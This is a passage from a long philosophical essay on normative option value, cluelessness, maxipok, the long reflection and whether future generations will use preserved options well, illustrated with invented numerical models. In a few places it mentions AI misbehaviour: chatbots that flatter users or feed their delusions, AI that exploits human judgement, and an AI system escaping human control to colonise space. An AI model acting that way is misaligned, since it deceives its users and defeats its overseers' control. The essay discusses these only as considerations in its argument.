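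He replaces the single expected value with a range that covers every reasonable way of filling in the missing details. One act is better than another only if it comes out better however those details are filled in. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan to preserve options would do somewhere between −50 and +60 units of good compared with doing nothing. On his view, the minister has no impartial reason to choose the plan or to reject it. If the plan also brought a certain benefit of 5, the range would be −45 to +65, and she would still have no impartial reason either way. If the unknown effects had cancelled out exactly, the benefit of 5 would have been enough to favor the plan.

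He gives two main reasons for expecting such wide ranges. First, what we know puts very few limits on how to model the possibilities nobody has thought of, and it is a biased guide to them because people tend to notice the possibilities that interest them. Second, the possibilities we have thought of are too vague to show whether an act's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. He also rejects the suggestion that the unknown effects cancel out. Discovering a new consideration should change someone's view of what else she may be missing, so it is hard to maintain that the remaining unknown effects balance exactly.

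One of his examples shows the difficulty with a project meant to prevent lock-in. The project moves ten percentage points of probability from a future run by rogue AI to one run by benevolent people, but it also accidentally moves one percentage point from the rogue future to a malevolent one. Let b be how much better the benevolent future is than the rogue one, and m how much worse the malevolent future is. The expected gain is 0.1b − 0.01m, so the project does good only if m is less than ten times b. That is hard to judge from the labels "rogue", "benevolent" and "malevolent" alone. The project's supporters could therefore be right about which future is best and what the project mostly does, and still not know whether it is worth doing.

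### Can people leave it to their successors?

DiGiovanni doesn't think capacity-building, which means handing our resources to people who will understand more, solves the problem that we understand too little to act well. It seems like a natural solution because it relies on option value.

Some forms of capacity-building, such as starting a movement or seeking influence over governments, have large effects on the rest of the world. He grants that gaining power for certain values usually helps those values. But the power that "our values" will have in the distant future depends on many things, and changing one may disrupt the others. For instance, if the United States won a race to build advanced AI, liberal democracy might gain influence, but the rush might also make the AI more dangerous.

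He accepts that quieter forms of capacity-building, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively, could help later people find and carry out better projects. But they could also do harm. If an altruist saves her money, others may copy her, and a project that could only have succeeded this year may go unfunded. If she spends her evenings on one philosophical problem, she may later be drawn to a worse plan than she would otherwise have followed. He knows that these worries sound like nitpicking, but he replies that the intended benefit is speculative too, and that we take it more seriously mainly because we intended it.

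In the 2026 post, he leaves this route slightly more open. He says that people who accept most of his argument should save resources until things are clearer, if they think this avoids arbitrary guesses, instead of pursuing the many popular projects that rely on such guesses. On this reading, his argument could rule out most rivals to Dai's principle but not the principle itself.

A defender of option value might argue that she can favour survival for the sake of human agency without predicting whether the future will contain more happiness than suffering, because extinction ends every option and survival lets people correct their mistakes. Some critics reply that if she values agency for what people will do with it, she must expect them to do more good than harm, which is itself a forecast. She could avoid the forecast by valuing agency whatever people do, but she would then have adopted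 a particular theory of value and could no longer claim to be waiting to find out which theory is true. Dai's definition relies on the forecast, because he wants people to keep the ability to do the best thing so that they will eventually do it. He therefore has to defend the forecast.

### The unknown value of the future

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, quantifies the bet. Its main evidence is that forecasts lose accuracy quickly. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for twenty years and found that the accuracy of their forecasts fell towards chance by five years out. The usual arguments for preventing extinction depend on a much longer forecast, that people will on average have good lives for a hundred million years or more.

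The preprint distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. On the strong version, we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, so we should treat each good future and its bad counterpart as equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future is then zero, and the case for preventing extinction depends on the people alive today. Earlier researchers estimated the effect of spending $250 billion on health systems to cut the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1% of its current level. If only present lives count, this costs more than $100 per year of life saved on all but one of their estimates, which makes it less cost-effective than the best global health charities.

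On the weak version, we know a little. If we expect the future to contain 10^16 years of human life, being just 50.1% confident that it will be good on balance is apparently enough for the spending to beat the charities on four of the six estimates.

On the preprint's assumptions, a probability of 50.1% makes survival worth about ten trillion years of good life, while 49.9% makes it equally harmful. Someone who is truly clueless can't tell these probabilities apart, so she can't tell whether preventing extinction is one of the best things she could do or one of the worst. The preprint avoids this problem by settling on exactly 50% in the strong case, which DiGiovanni would regard as false precision.

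Experts' failure to predict elections doesn't show that good and bad futures are equally likely. People generally try to avoid what makes them miserable, and may continue to do so as long as they exist. The preprint answers that wild animals and digital minds may outnumber humans, and that evolution has favoured some kinds of suffering. These are reasons for doubt, but they are also claims about the distant future that someone who knew nothing about it couldn't use.

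Option value can break the symmetry. Suppose a good future is worth +100 and a bad one −100, and each is equally likely. If people in a bad future have a chance r of recognising that it is bad and raising its value to zero, the average rises from zero to 50r. Dai could argue that this is why people should protect their ability to correct course. But people in a good future might also ruin it. If they have a chance s of reducing its value to zero, the average becomes 50(r − s). Survival then has positive expected value only if people are more likely to mend a bad future than to ruin a good one, which depends on who is in charge.

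### How strong is the case for cluelessness?

MacAskill and Greaves have argued that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that only an uncertain person, not an unaware one, can say exactly what the possible outcomes are. The difference is real, but it may be one of degree, since the minister cannot describe in detail even the possible consequences of an ordinary budget.

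Ngo argues that people make everyday decisions with crude models and many blind spots, yet nobody concludes that they have no idea what to do. DiGiovanni answers that everyday judgement has a record of success and rests on some understanding of how things work, whereas attempts to improve the whole future lack both. He says such understanding is too coarse when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

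Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited critics to test the argument in an essay competition. One entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, questions whether anyone can say where understanding becomes too coarse to trust. It claims that a person can justifiably compare acts by their total effects in at least some contrived situations.

Another entrant objected to the rule that an act counts as better only if it comes out better on every reasonable way of filling in the details. Under this rule, a project that might prevent an enormous amount of torture is no better than doing nothing if, on a single reasonable estimate, it would add a nanosecond of torture. The entrant proposed degrees of preference instead. The simplest version subtracts the share of the range below zero from the share above it. The minister's plan, with a range of −50 to +60, would score about 0.09, a very slight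 preference. Adding the certain benefit of 5 would double the score to 0.18, whereas under DiGiovanni's rule it makes no difference.

This entrant thought that research and flexible resources do relatively well by this standard. A new discovery can easily show that a specific project is harmful, but it is less likely to show that about money in the bank, because the owner can respond to the discovery. This seems to be the best available argument for option value under cluelessness, and it fits Dai's emphasis on theories nobody has thought of yet. It assumes that the owner responds well and that saving the money had no large side effects in the meantime.

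DiGiovanni wasn't persuaded, because he thinks the ends of the ranges are too vague to say which side of zero has the larger share. A judge in the competition found a technical fault in a version of the proposal that compares two acts by the midpoints of their ranges. Under that version, adding the same consequences to both acts can reverse their ranking. The entrant replied that the alternative is worse. Both sides' rules have awkward results, so the all-or-nothing rule is too doubtful to support the claim that nobody has any impartial reason to preserve options, though the graded rule doesn't show that the reason is strong.

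It is also easier to tell which acts keep an option open when the option is specific. The minister can be nearly certain that keeping the colony leaves it possible to restore the screwworm and that burning it does not. She can be this confident even if she has no idea how restoring the fly would affect the world in a thousand years. If someone asks her instead to "increase humanity's options", she needs to predict both how her act will affect those options and what people will do with them. Her predictions are likely to be poor, and ordinary rules of thumb may serve her better.

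A more modest response to cluelessness is to set aside the effects she can't weigh and act on the rest. This barely brings her closer to Dai's view, because most of an option's value lies in the distant effects she has set aside. The effects she can weigh are mostly near ones, such as the suffering of animals with larvae in their wounds. They give her a clear reason to exterminate the fly soon, but only a faint one to pay for the colony. She has even that faint reason only if she counts the chance that a future generation may want the species back among the effects she can weigh.

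## What does the principle recommend, and do ordinary rules of thumb do as well?

Dai names a goal but says little about how to pursue it. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* developed a similar idea in more detail twelve years earlier. He suggests that our understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he thinks there is "a great option value in preserving—and ideally improving—our ability to recognise value" and to act on it. On this view, the best way to make the future valuable is probably to ensure that humanity later has great powers and tends to use them wisely.

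### Bostrom's rule of thumb

For people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, Bostrom proposes maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He doesn't claim that the rule always holds, since people have other moral aims too. Maxipok differs from maximin, which favours the act with the best worst case. Extinction is a possible result of anything we do, so maximin would have us act as if it were about to happen.

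Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Humanity might survive but never develop the technology it could have, or develop it and then permanently waste nearly all of its potential. People can recognise extinction and stagnation without knowing what is valuable, but recognising waste requires some view of value. For example, a rich civilisation of unconscious machines would be a terrible waste if only conscious beings matter, but perhaps not if intellectual achievement is valuable in itself. So a rule meant for people who are unsure about value still requires them to make some judgements about it.

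Bostrom treats moral doubt like doubt about facts. A cave is unsafe for anyone who can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Suppose some event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects. If we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but sure that losing it wouldn't be good, we similarly have a reason to prevent the event. This argument is easy to accept because no theory under consideration favours the loss. It doesn't settle whether to exterminate the screwworm fly, because doing so would spare animals terrible suffering.

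Bostrom also imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he thinks they would still face an existential risk, because they might choose a future that only seemed best at the time.

Dai's principle is broader in two ways. Bostrom is unsure about humanity's ultimate aims, while Dai is also unsure how a rational agent would pursue them. A civilisation that knew exactly what was good could still ruin its prospects by following a bad theory of choice and giving in to a threat it would have ignored under a better one. Dai also wants people to keep "the most resources", so losing a tenth of the reachable galaxies would be a serious loss by his standard. Bostrom wants humanity to have vast resources too, but under maxipok every outcome that avoids catastrophe is equally acceptable.

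Dai distinguishes option value from survival. He asked for a clearer title on a post that criticised the option-value argument for preventing extinction. He worried that readers would take the post as a criticism of increasing option value in general, and that preventing extinction would become the standard example of the idea.

### Four recommendations

Bostrom thinks humanity should aim for far better knowledge and judgement, more ability to coordinate, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values. Coordination and resources give people more options. Knowledge helps them see where each option leads, and good values make them want the right ones. Dai's principle similarly recommends reducing existential risk, avoiding lock-in, improving moral inquiry and gathering resources.

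A simple model combines these aims. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next few centuries. If it survives, it has a 50% chance of remaining free to change course, and if it remains free, a 20% chance of working out what is best. Suppose also that it will control 80% of the resources it might have had. Multiplying these invented figures, and assuming that people act on what they learn, humanity can expect to achieve 7.2% of the best possible future. The table shows the effect of raising each figure by ten percentage points while holding the others fixed.

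| Change | Expected share | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, from 90% to 100% | 8.0% | 11% |
| Freedom to change course, from 50% to 60% | 8.6% | 20% |
| Working out what is best, from 20% to 30% | 10.8% | 50% |
| Resources, from 80% to 90% | 8.1% | 12.5% |

A ten-point gain is worth most where the starting figure is lowest. So someone who thinks, as Dai does, that we are very far from understanding value has a reason to care about philosophy even if extinction is a serious threat. But ten points of moral understanding may be much harder to gain than ten points of safety, and someone who put the chance of survival at 20% would rank the aims differently.

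Reducing existential risk follows most directly from the principle, because extinction would make the product zero. Bostrom argues that many moral outlooks support reducing this risk. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, rejects utilitarianism as a guide here but thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Others may feel that they hold their ancestors' inheritance in trust, or that God would be displeased to see his creation destroyed. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition, since it might prevent a worse one.

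People avoid lock-in so that they can act on what they learn. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, suggests several ways to delay it. Governments could agree to slow the development of advanced AI, write treaties that lapse unless renewed, and temporarily ban claiming or settling territory in space.

Moral inquiry matters because waiting is pointless if nobody learns anything. Dai thinks attacking the hardest problems directly is very difficult and probably not the best use of philosophers' time. He would like more of them to explain the problems relevant to AI safety to the researchers and decision-makers who don't yet see them.

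Gathering resources is the recommendation that needs the most care. Bostrom warns that a civilisation may destroy itself if it acquires some technologies before it has enough insight and coordination to handle them. Civilisation might not have survived the atomic bomb if anyone could have built one in a kitchen, but the bomb requires weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which is rare and expensive to make. Refusing to develop further may not be safe either. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out. It needs to burn fuel faster for a while to reach space, where it can travel safely for a very long time.

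### The long reflection and viatopia

Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that humanity as a whole eventually follow these recommendations, in a period they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines that people would first make themselves safe from existential catastrophe, then spend perhaps centuries working out what sort of future is best before doing anything irreversible, such as redesigning human nature.

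Some AI researchers already plan around this idea. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, the AI safety researcher Mark Xu says he wants to defer all philosophically confusing questions to the long reflection as far as possible. In the meantime, he hopes to produce AIs that help preserve option value, including "philosophical option value", by using methods for controlling AI systems that might not share our aims.

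MacAskill has more recently used "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, though it is not ideal itself. Unlike the long reflection, which is a period of time, viatopia is a condition a society could be in while ordinary life continued. Both ideas let people agree on a next step without agreeing on the ultimate goal.

Dai discusses two elements of viatopia, helping people reflect on their values and organising public debate so that better arguments win over time. He sees several obstacles. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the intellectual capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make matters worse. People also adopt moral views partly to gain status, but rarely admit this because doing so lowers their status. Dai concludes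 that viatopia probably requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. The breakthrough would also have to convince everyone.

If he is right, viatopia can't postpone all the hard philosophy, because people need to do some of it to build the institutions for doing the rest. This may be too strict, since courts and scientific journals work tolerably well without a complete theory of evidence, and a society could improve its debates without first proving what an ideal debate would be. But judges and scientists eventually discover some of their mistakes through new evidence, and it is less clear how a society would discover that its debates had led to the wrong values.

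Heading for such a state is also risky. *Modelling vantage points* presents a decision model in which an agent either acts now or first moves to a "vantage point" from which it can choose better. The agent has to weigh the information it would gain by moving against the risk that its values will have changed. The computational results even suggest that, under some conditions, having more options in the future makes waiting less attractive.

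### Can AI help with the philosophy?

Dai favours pausing AI development, probably for several decades, and thinks some problems may be impossible to solve in time without a long pause. People may need to understand consciousness to know how to treat AI systems. Advanced AI might concentrate power in ways that no institution can prevent. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which he expects to take at least several decades, judging by progress in metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. Ideally, people would also use the pause to enhance human intelligence.

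MacAskill also supports a pause, but he would start it once AI has reached roughly human level. Another participant in a discussion with Dai guessed that a pause might do ten times as much good if AI could already help with the problems. Human philosophers are few and slow, and capable AI systems could work on the same questions in enormous numbers.

Dai asks why there should be only one pause. An early pause would set a precedent for later ones and give researchers time to make AI better at philosophy. He expects AI to be unusually bad at philosophy otherwise, because developers train it on huge amounts of data or with quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers neither. By the time of a later pause, AI might have sped up science, coding and the manipulation of people much more than the fields that could help us decide how to use those abilities.

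AI might even slow philosophy down by producing bad arguments that people find convincing. Dai thinks AI systems may find it easier to exploit human judgement than to make real progress, and points to reports of chatbots that flatter their users or encourage their delusions. Philosophical debates also branch, because each argument has several possible replies and each reply has several more. AI could explore many more branches than people can, but it might choose the wrong ones or produce more material than anyone has time to read. People would then be tempted to let it draw the conclusions for them.

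He isn't certain about any of this. He also says it is plausible that AI will accelerate philosophy more than science, because philosophers, unlike scientists, mostly don't have to wait for experimental results.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a longer pause would achieve. MacAskill thinks the benefit of slowing AI progress grows no faster than the logarithm of the time gained. Stretching a burst of very rapid progress from six months to a year would then do at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to arrange. Dai replies that humanity may need to solve several problems to reach a near-best future. To illustrate, he gives the chance of solving one problem during a pause of length x as:

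1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If x is in years, the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The chance of solving four such problems is this figure to the fourth power, or about 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade of the pause therefore does slightly more good than the first, and almost thirty times as much good as extending the pause from six months to a year.

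Neither man has evidence for the shape of his curve. Dai's example assumes that solving one problem doesn't make solving the others more likely, but elsewhere he treats metaphilosophy as something that would help with many of them. If one breakthrough made the rest solvable, the chance of solving everything would look more like the chance of solving one problem, and the early years would matter most.

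Other people on LessWrong doubt that a long pause would work. One pointed out that people have tried for centuries to solve some of these problems, such as getting those who act on our behalf to serve our interests, so a few more decades might not be enough. Another thought that a pause long enough to be useful would never happen. A third was more hopeful about progress in philosophy without a pause, arguing that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools and that theoretical computer science now makes the old problems tractable. A sceptic replied that restating a moral problem in a formal system removes whatever made people care about it.

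Dai's worry about feedback also applies to human philosophers. They can't run an experiment to find out whether a species has value in itself, and their opinions on the main theories of ethics barely changed over eleven years. If nobody can tell good philosophy from bad, a pause might only prolong philosophers' disagreements. This is presumably why Dai also wants to enhance human intelligence. His argument for pausing is strongest where AI would do harm by making people confident in wrong answers before they can correct them.

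### Is avoiding catastrophe the whole task?

Maxipok ignores how good the future will be if humanity avoids catastrophe. The Forethought researchers think this can lead people badly astray. They count a catastrophe as worth zero and divide the value of an act into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the act, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities with the act. The gain from the act is:

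(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from improving the futures in which it doesn't happen, and maxipok leaves this term out.

In one example, small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the first term, the gain from lower extinction risk, is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the second, the change in the future's value, is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government would do more harm than good, but maxipok recommends it. On these figures, it would have to eliminate an extinction risk of more than 5% to be worthwhile.

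Leaving out the second term would be harmless if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or extremely good, and nothing we did could change this. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself had said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually put its resources to their best use. The Forethought researchers reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Very rich people might turn to moral uses for their money once they run out of selfish ones, but some would want to collect galaxies and others would build temples to their god.

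A second argument is that value has an upper limit, which any thriving civilisation would nearly reach. A hundred billion happy people living in peace does seem close to ideal. But the badness of suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, and there are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If a good outcome for one solar system is nearly as good as possible, while suffering keeps getting worse as it spreads across the others, even a tiny chance of the worst future could make human survival bad in expectation, which would make this argument a strange basis for maxipok.

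The third argument is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. The Forethought researchers are undecided about this. Some people say they would trade years of ordinary life for a few hours of their greatest joy, but the senses generally respond less to each further increase in a stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

Even if the third argument is right, different groups may divide up the resources. If the people who would use resources best control 30% of them, the future will achieve roughly 30% of its potential. The Forethought researchers think the first division of space could last indefinitely, because the distances between stars may make a star system easy to defend. Small changes in each group's share would then matter enormously, even if they neither caused nor prevented a catastrophe.

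This depends on whether such changes last. The researchers think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. People could program AI systems to enforce a constitution, and the systems could keep exact copies of themselves to prevent their goals from drifting. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use such systems to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to rule forever. These mechanisms are plausible, but the comparison with extinction is a judgement rather than a calculation.

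MacAskill's own estimates suggest how large the second term could be. In a passage that Dai quotes, MacAskill now thinks the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential on average if humanity survives. Suppose the figure is 10% and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. Eliminating the remaining risk would add one percentage point of humanity's potential. Raising the average from 10% to 12% would add 1.8 points, with the risk unchanged. Dai is similarly pessimistic about the future but reluctant to put a number on it.

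The criticism is less damaging to Dai's principle than to maxipok, because option value comes in degrees. A world government that made people less free to change course would reduce option value, even if they could still have an acceptable future. But the Forethought researchers also want people to improve any lock-in that occurs, for example by increasing the influence of better moral outlooks when space is first settled. Someone who doesn't know which outlooks are better can't follow this advice directly. She might favour the ones most open to correction, or try to prevent any single outlook from controlling everything.

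### Ngo's objection

Ngo shares many of these aims but doubts that anyone needs Dai's principle to achieve them. In his reply to Dai on LessWrong, he distinguished precise reasoning about outcomes, which utilitarianism mostly relies on, from broad rules that work well in many situations, such as the moral rule "don't kill people". Nobody can foresee all the effects of an act on other intelligent people, so Ngo thinks we should often follow rules that seem reliable even when we don't know exactly why they work.

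Ngo argued that, apart from existential risk, Dai's strategy leads to roughly the priorities of classical liberalism, the tradition of individual liberty and limited government. People prevent global lock-in by opposing expansionist powers like the Nazis, domestic lock-in by upholding democracy, and ideological lock-in by protecting free speech. They give their descendants more options through economic growth. Ngo didn't think the overlap was a coincidence, because good rules of thumb often have many independent justifications.

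He also thought philosophy was one of the riskier ways to arrive at them. Intellectuals have often been the keenest believers in detailed systems such as communism, while most people took them less seriously. The world might therefore be better off with less philosophy, just as it might be better off without the technology to redirect asteroids, because that technology could also steer one towards Earth. He agreed that many ordinary rules break down for existential risk, but gave examples of LessWrong's influence backfiring there. Its warnings about AI had drawn in people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose involvement he considered destructive, and some people working on AI safety had encouraged expectations of conflict with China.

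Dai answered that Ngo was equating careful philosophical reasoning with intellectualism. He accepted that a little philosophy could be worse than none, and said he wasn't trying to push random people into it. But he thought the overlap with classical liberalism was only partial. One of his top priorities is to get more people to base their moral views on careful reasoning instead of competition for status, which classical liberals don't usually ask for. He also asked whether Ngo's rules were reliable enough without an explicit principle, like normative option value, that would let people adjust them to the circumstances.

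Ngo suspected that Dai was using "careful thinking" to mean whatever had made Dai himself successful. If most academic philosophy is bad and even LessWrong's leading figure wasn't careful enough, hardly anyone qualifies. Ngo said his own best ideas came from being less careful than other people and improving his half-formed thoughts later. Dai didn't object to this, as long as people didn't become overconfident in unfinished ideas. Ngo then asked for historical examples in which careful philosophy, or the lack of it, had mattered most.

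Dai's examples of harm from careless thinking were social Darwinism, revolutions based on flawed ideologies, and AI companies that try to save the world by racing each other. On the positive side, he mentioned the idea of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is good from what is natural. He also thought that because AI researchers now know about moral uncertainty, they rarely propose programming an AI with the one true morality.

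### Weighing the examples

The fight against the Nazis supports Ngo. Millions of people opposed them without any theory of option value, and anyone who had waited for one would have acted too late. The history of communism also supports him, unless Dai can explain how people at the time could have known that its philosophy was careless. If we call an argument careful only when it turns out well, no historical failure can count as evidence against careful philosophy. Dai needs a test that people can apply in advance. One possible test is how an argument's supporters treat irreversible steps, since someone who admits she may be wrong has less reason to abolish every institution that might correct her.

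Dai's most detailed example is China's attempt in the early twentieth century to replace its monarchy with a democratic republic. He thinks Sun Yat-sen and other revolutionaries adopted democracy almost overnight, without the institutions and habits it needs, and that this contributed to years of warlord rule and the later Communist victory. According to an accompanying text that Gemini wrote under Dai's direction, the Enlightenment idea of natural rights made democracy look like something people could simply declare. If this is right, the revolutionaries applied a good liberal rule in the wrong circumstances. Dai thinks an explicit principle would help people avoid this kind of mistake.

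But the revolutionaries couldn't have learned how to build courts or control an army from a better theory of rights. They needed practical knowledge of politics, which is closer to what Ngo recommends. The text suggests that they could have worked for gradual reform with strongmen such as Yuan Shikai, but Yuan became president in 1912, dissolved parliament two years later and then tried to make himself emperor. The idea of natural rights wasn't purely a failure either. Many of the people who built the democracies that Ngo wants to protect believed in it, however weak its philosophical foundations.

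The naturalistic fallacy is weak evidence too. The philosopher G. E. Moore named it in 1903, and Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law four years later. His argument may have discouraged some bad moral philosophy, but it didn't stop governments from acting on crude ideas about natural fitness. Dai's point about AI researchers is more promising, although it is hard to know what they would have proposed if philosophers had never written about moral uncertainty.

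The history of AI safety is evidence for both Dai's view and Ngo's. Dai's warning to Yudkowsky suggests that careful thought could have helped, but Ngo can answer that clever people who cared a great deal about the future ignored the warning. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that people in the LessWrong and effective altruism communities, himself included, are reluctant to consider how incentives and power affect their thinking. His own case shows that someone can know a principle and still not notice when it applies, since he often discusses this problem in the abstract but overlooked it when he accepted a job offer he now regrets.

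Dai's case for an explicit principle is strongest when the rules conflict. If anyone could make a deadly pathogen at home, free speech would be a reason to let people publish the method, and survival would be a reason to suppress it. Bostrom thinks some future dangers might require states to monitor every significant group or individual within their borders, which a classical liberal would normally oppose. The rule "protect free speech" can't settle how much surveillance is justified. Option value at least shows that we should compare the chance that a pathogen ends every option with the chance that the surveillance becomes a permanent tyranny. But it doesn't supply the probabilities, and a government that wanted more power could easily exaggerate the first one. Bostrom himself warns that people could use speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions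 on civil liberties. A firm rule against such measures would be harder to abuse, though less flexible.

Traditional rules may also give poor advice about situations that the people who made them never faced. A liberal tradition that goes back to Locke lets people acquire unowned land by working it, as long as they leave enough for others. If the first settlers in space can defend their territory forever, this rule could give most of the universe to whoever builds the fastest ships, even though it might seem generous because there are so many stars. Someone following Dai's principle would delay the claims until people had a better idea of what the territory was for, and would have to persuade every country that could launch a ship to wait too.

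## Will those who hold the options later use them well?

Delaying the settlement of space helps only if the people who eventually go make better choices than today's settlers would. A trustee who saves her endowment takes a similar risk, because someone else may control the money by the time anyone learns which theory is true. Several critics think this is the weakest part of the case for option value.

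Most writers on this question discuss the option MacAskill relied on, letting humanity die out later if that proves best. According to *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people are least likely to have this choice in the futures where they most need it. For example, an economy might run on the labour of billions of suffering digital minds. To shut it down, people would have to notice the suffering, care about it, and act together against everyone who profits. A society that could do all this would probably never have built such an economy. The post recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst futures now, because we can't expect their inhabitants to fix them later. It doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

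Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, had made a similar point about colonising space, which they expect to account for most of the good or harm in humanity's future. Later generations might discover that colonisation would be bad and decide against it. They would need good enough values and information to see the problem, enough unselfishness to give up the profits, and enough coordination to stop any single group from launching a ship. Lacking any one of these would defeat the plan, so a little moral progress would achieve nothing. People who had them all would probably have colonised space fairly decently anyway. Most of the harm would come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI system that had escaped human control, and these agents would not decide against colonisation.

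In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the future has a 90% chance of being worth between −0.9 and +0.9, and the option not to colonise adds 0.07. That is roughly a third of the 0.22 or so that successors would add if they always stopped a bad future, assuming the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still conclude that preventing extinction does good on most views that judge acts by their results, but mainly for other reasons. For example, the same efforts help prevent smaller catastrophes, after which civilisation might recover with worse values.

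### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, breaks Bostrom's version of the argument into steps:

1. We are deeply unsure what our ultimate aims should be.
2. If we are, it is very valuable to keep, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it.
3. So keeping that ability is very valuable.
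4. Preventing extinction keeps that ability.
5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

Rozendal rejects premise 2, arguing that an option is worth something only if someone can use it, and that people will leave a bad course only if they are both able and motivated to. If they are both, the future is unlikely to be bad in the first place. A little option value remains, because a wise and powerful humanity might occasionally find that it could do no better than die out. But the option of extinction can also do harm, since a small group might use it to end humanity when the future looked excellent. Rozendal concludes that option value is "neither clearly positive, nor big".

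Two objections seem to be mixed up here. The first, that survivors may lack wisdom, is a good challenge to premise 4. The second, that wise survivors would have no use for the option, is less convincing. If the trustee learns that B is true and switches to it, her money does good because she switched. It would be odd to call the option to switch worthless because anyone wise enough to use it was bound to do well. Both Rozendal, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz, find so little option value partly because they count only escapes from a bad future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they are leaving out the more general value of keeping options open. Dai's principle also covers the chance to turn a decent future into a much better one.

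The doubt about premise 4 applies to both kinds of choice, because foolish or selfish successors will waste a good opportunity as readily as ignore a disaster.

### The trustee's successors

In the basic example, waiting was worth 72 and acting now was worth 60. Suppose that the trustee's successors will use the money well with probability h and otherwise waste it. Waiting is then worth 72h, which is more than 60 only if h is above about 83%.

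Successors may do worse than waste the money. Suppose that misusing a full endowment does 100 units of harm. Waiting uses up a tenth of the endowment, so the successors can do 90 units of harm with what is left. The value of waiting is:

72h − 90(1 − h)

When h is 0.9, this comes to 64.8 − 9 = 55.8, so the trustee should act now even though she has a 90% chance of a good successor. The table shows how much the decision depends on what bad successors do.

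| If successors do not use the money well, they | Waiting, with h = 0.9 | Lowest h that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore any answer and follow theory A | 70.2 | 33% |
| Waste the money | 64.8 | 83% |
| Do 100 units of harm per full endowment | 55.8 | 93% |
| Do 1,000 units of harm per full endowment | −25.2 | 99% |

The trustee can wait even when she has very little trust in the people who will later control the money, as long as they are merely stubborn. But if they might use it to torture people, hardly any real institution would be trustworthy enough to justify waiting.

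Growing the endowment doesn't always help. In the third row of the table, each unit of money does good on average only if h is above about 56%. Below that, a trustee who doubles her endowment doubles the harm she should expect. One commenter on the forum post called this "option disvalue" and gave the example of an option to lose control of the future altogether.

The example leaves out much that could favour waiting. It assumes that the trustee would use the money well today. If she had a 10% chance of wasting it, acting now would be worth only 54, and waiting would match that if her successors had a 75% chance of using the money well. The example also treats learning and good conduct as unrelated, though a society careful enough to find the truth about value may be more likely to act on it. Suppose that successors who learn the answer always use the money well, while those who don't learn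 it waste the money 40% of the time. Since half of them learn it, 80% use the money well overall. That would be too few to justify waiting if learning and conduct were unrelated, but here waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 60) = 61.2, slightly more than the 60 from acting at once.

Successors can also be useful without sharing all of the trustee's aims. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine someone who cares only about X, and later people who care equally about X, Y and Z. Letting the later people decide might still produce more X, because they would know much more about the universe. If they spent a third of the money on X, they would have to be more than three times as effective as the first person to produce more of it. That is plausible for medicine over a century or two, but nobody knows whether it is plausible for ethics.

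The biggest omission is the trustee's ability to change h. She can choose her successors, write rules for them, or give someone the power to dismiss them. In the third row of the table, raising h from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 16.2 units to the value of waiting, while eliminating the cost of delay would add only 4.4 at the lower figure. If misuse could do serious harm, she should care more about who gets the money than about how much is left.

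### Views that put suffering first

Some moral views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. On the strongest of them, a universe with nobody in it is about as good as a universe can be, so the happy futures that survival makes possible count for little compared with the terrible ones. People who hold these views worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

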